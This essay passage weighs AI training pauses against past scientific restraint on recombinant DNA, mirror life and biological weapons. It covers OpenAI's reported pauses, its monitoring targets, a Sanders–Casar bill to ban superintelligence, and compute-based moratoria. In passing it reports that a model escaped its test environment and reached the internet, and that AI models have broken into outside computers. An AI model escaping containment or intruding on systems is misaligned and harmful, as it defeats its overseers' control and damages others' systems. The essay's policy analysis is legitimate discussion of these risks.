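OpenAI acted alone on August 18 when it announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of training, for the latest models it intended to release. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks* gives two reasons, the attack on Hugging Face in July and tests suggesting that the forthcoming model Astra might have "critical" cyberattack abilities. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold after the two weeks.

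OpenAI used the pause to improve its monitoring. According to Liu (2026), in *急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, it wanted an alert within 30 minutes of any suspicious activity, and estimated that the monitoring would need about 20 per cent as much computing as the work being monitored. OpenAI accepted this substantial extra computing while investors were complaining about its slow growth. But outsiders could not confirm what it had done. Liu reports that some people suspected marketing, or thought that labs might start using safety to explain training runs that had gone badly.

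Rivals have little reason to join a pause that nobody can check. OpenAI's restrictions on Astra had barely changed its total training. OpenAI paused again on 20 September after a model escaped from its test environment and reached the internet, according to SnipVote's *OpenAI pauses training of its 'most capable models'* (2026), which summarises a report in The Verge. By mid-November it had released GPT-6.2 Astra, which the research group Epoch AI rated roughly level with Anthropic's best public model. The pauses may have made OpenAI's training safer, but OpenAI did not give up this line of research.

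The most ambitious attempt is a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced on 23 September. It would ban superintelligence permanently and pause development of the most advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). After that, developers of advanced systems would need federal approval before deploying them. Some violations could lead to 20 years in prison.

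Several people who work at AI companies have endorsed the bill, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind. They are asking the government to restrict their own industry, much as the biologists asked funders to stop paying for mirror cells. The bill has not become law, and it has little chance in a Congress controlled by Republicans.

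The bill's permanent ban would be hard to apply because of how it defines superintelligence. A system counts if it exceeds human cognitive ability, or if it could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Today's models already do better than most people at many intellectual tasks and worse at others, so officials and companies could argue endlessly about the first test. Officials might be able to apply the second only to a finished system, when it could already be too late. The temporary pause is more useful because it would take effect earlier. The biologists faced the same difficulty with mirror cells and proposed limits on the cells' parts.

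### What made restraint possible

| | Biological weapons | Recombinant DNA | Mirror life | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who had to stop | A few governments | A small field | A handful of groups | A few leading labs and many followers |
| Profit at stake | Almost none | Little at first | Little from the cell, more from its precursors | Enormous |
| Where the line fell | Clear for weapons, unclear for research | Clear | Clear for the cell, disputed for the ribosome | Disputed |
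| Evidence of danger | Known diseases | Theoretical | Laboratory data on molecules | Real incidents with current models |

Compared with the other cases, AI is a better candidate for relinquishment than people often assume. Only a few companies can train the most capable models, fewer than the laboratories that Berg's letter had to reach. The danger is also easier to see. Nobody had fallen ill from recombinant DNA in 1974, and no mirror bacterium has ever existed, whereas AI models have already broken into other organisations' computers. Biologists stopped both lines of research because of arguments about the risks, so it doesn't always take a disaster to persuade people.

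Money is the largest difference. Devaraj and Isaacs's group had a grant of $4 million. OpenAI took in $6.7 billion in the second quarter of 2026, about 1,700 times as much, and still made an operating loss of $12.3 billion, according to figures from investors that Liu cites. A company in that position needs revenue from its next model. The biologists could give up mirror cells and still have other interesting work and most of their funding. A frontier lab that stopped developing more capable models would lose its main business, and its pretraining researchers would lose the work they do best.

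Joy's point about verification also suggests that a moratorium on AI training runs above a certain size would be more practical than his limit on knowledge. Inspectors would struggle to enforce a ban on dangerous research, because the same training methods can produce a harmless medical assistant or a dangerous agent. They could more easily count specialised chips and check how much computing a company uses for a single training run. But a moratorium would not withdraw the methods that toolmakers have already published, and as those methods improved, people could do more with runs below the limit. Officials would have to keep lowering the limit or restrict the methods as well.

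Gérard Escher, an adviser at the Swiss foundation GESDA, argued for "clear, narrow red lines" in mirror biology instead of sweeping global frameworks, as GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026) reports. AI labs might be able to do something similar, for example by agreeing not to let a model train its successor without human approval at each stage. That would leave medical and scientific uses of current models alone, and so answer the objection about lost benefits better than Joy did. But labs already use AI for much of their research, and they would have to agree on what counts as approval while suspecting each other of interpreting it loosely.

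They would also have much less time than the biologists, who started arguing about the mirror ribosome when a mirror cell was at least ten years away. OpenAI's target date for an automated AI researcher is about 15 months away.
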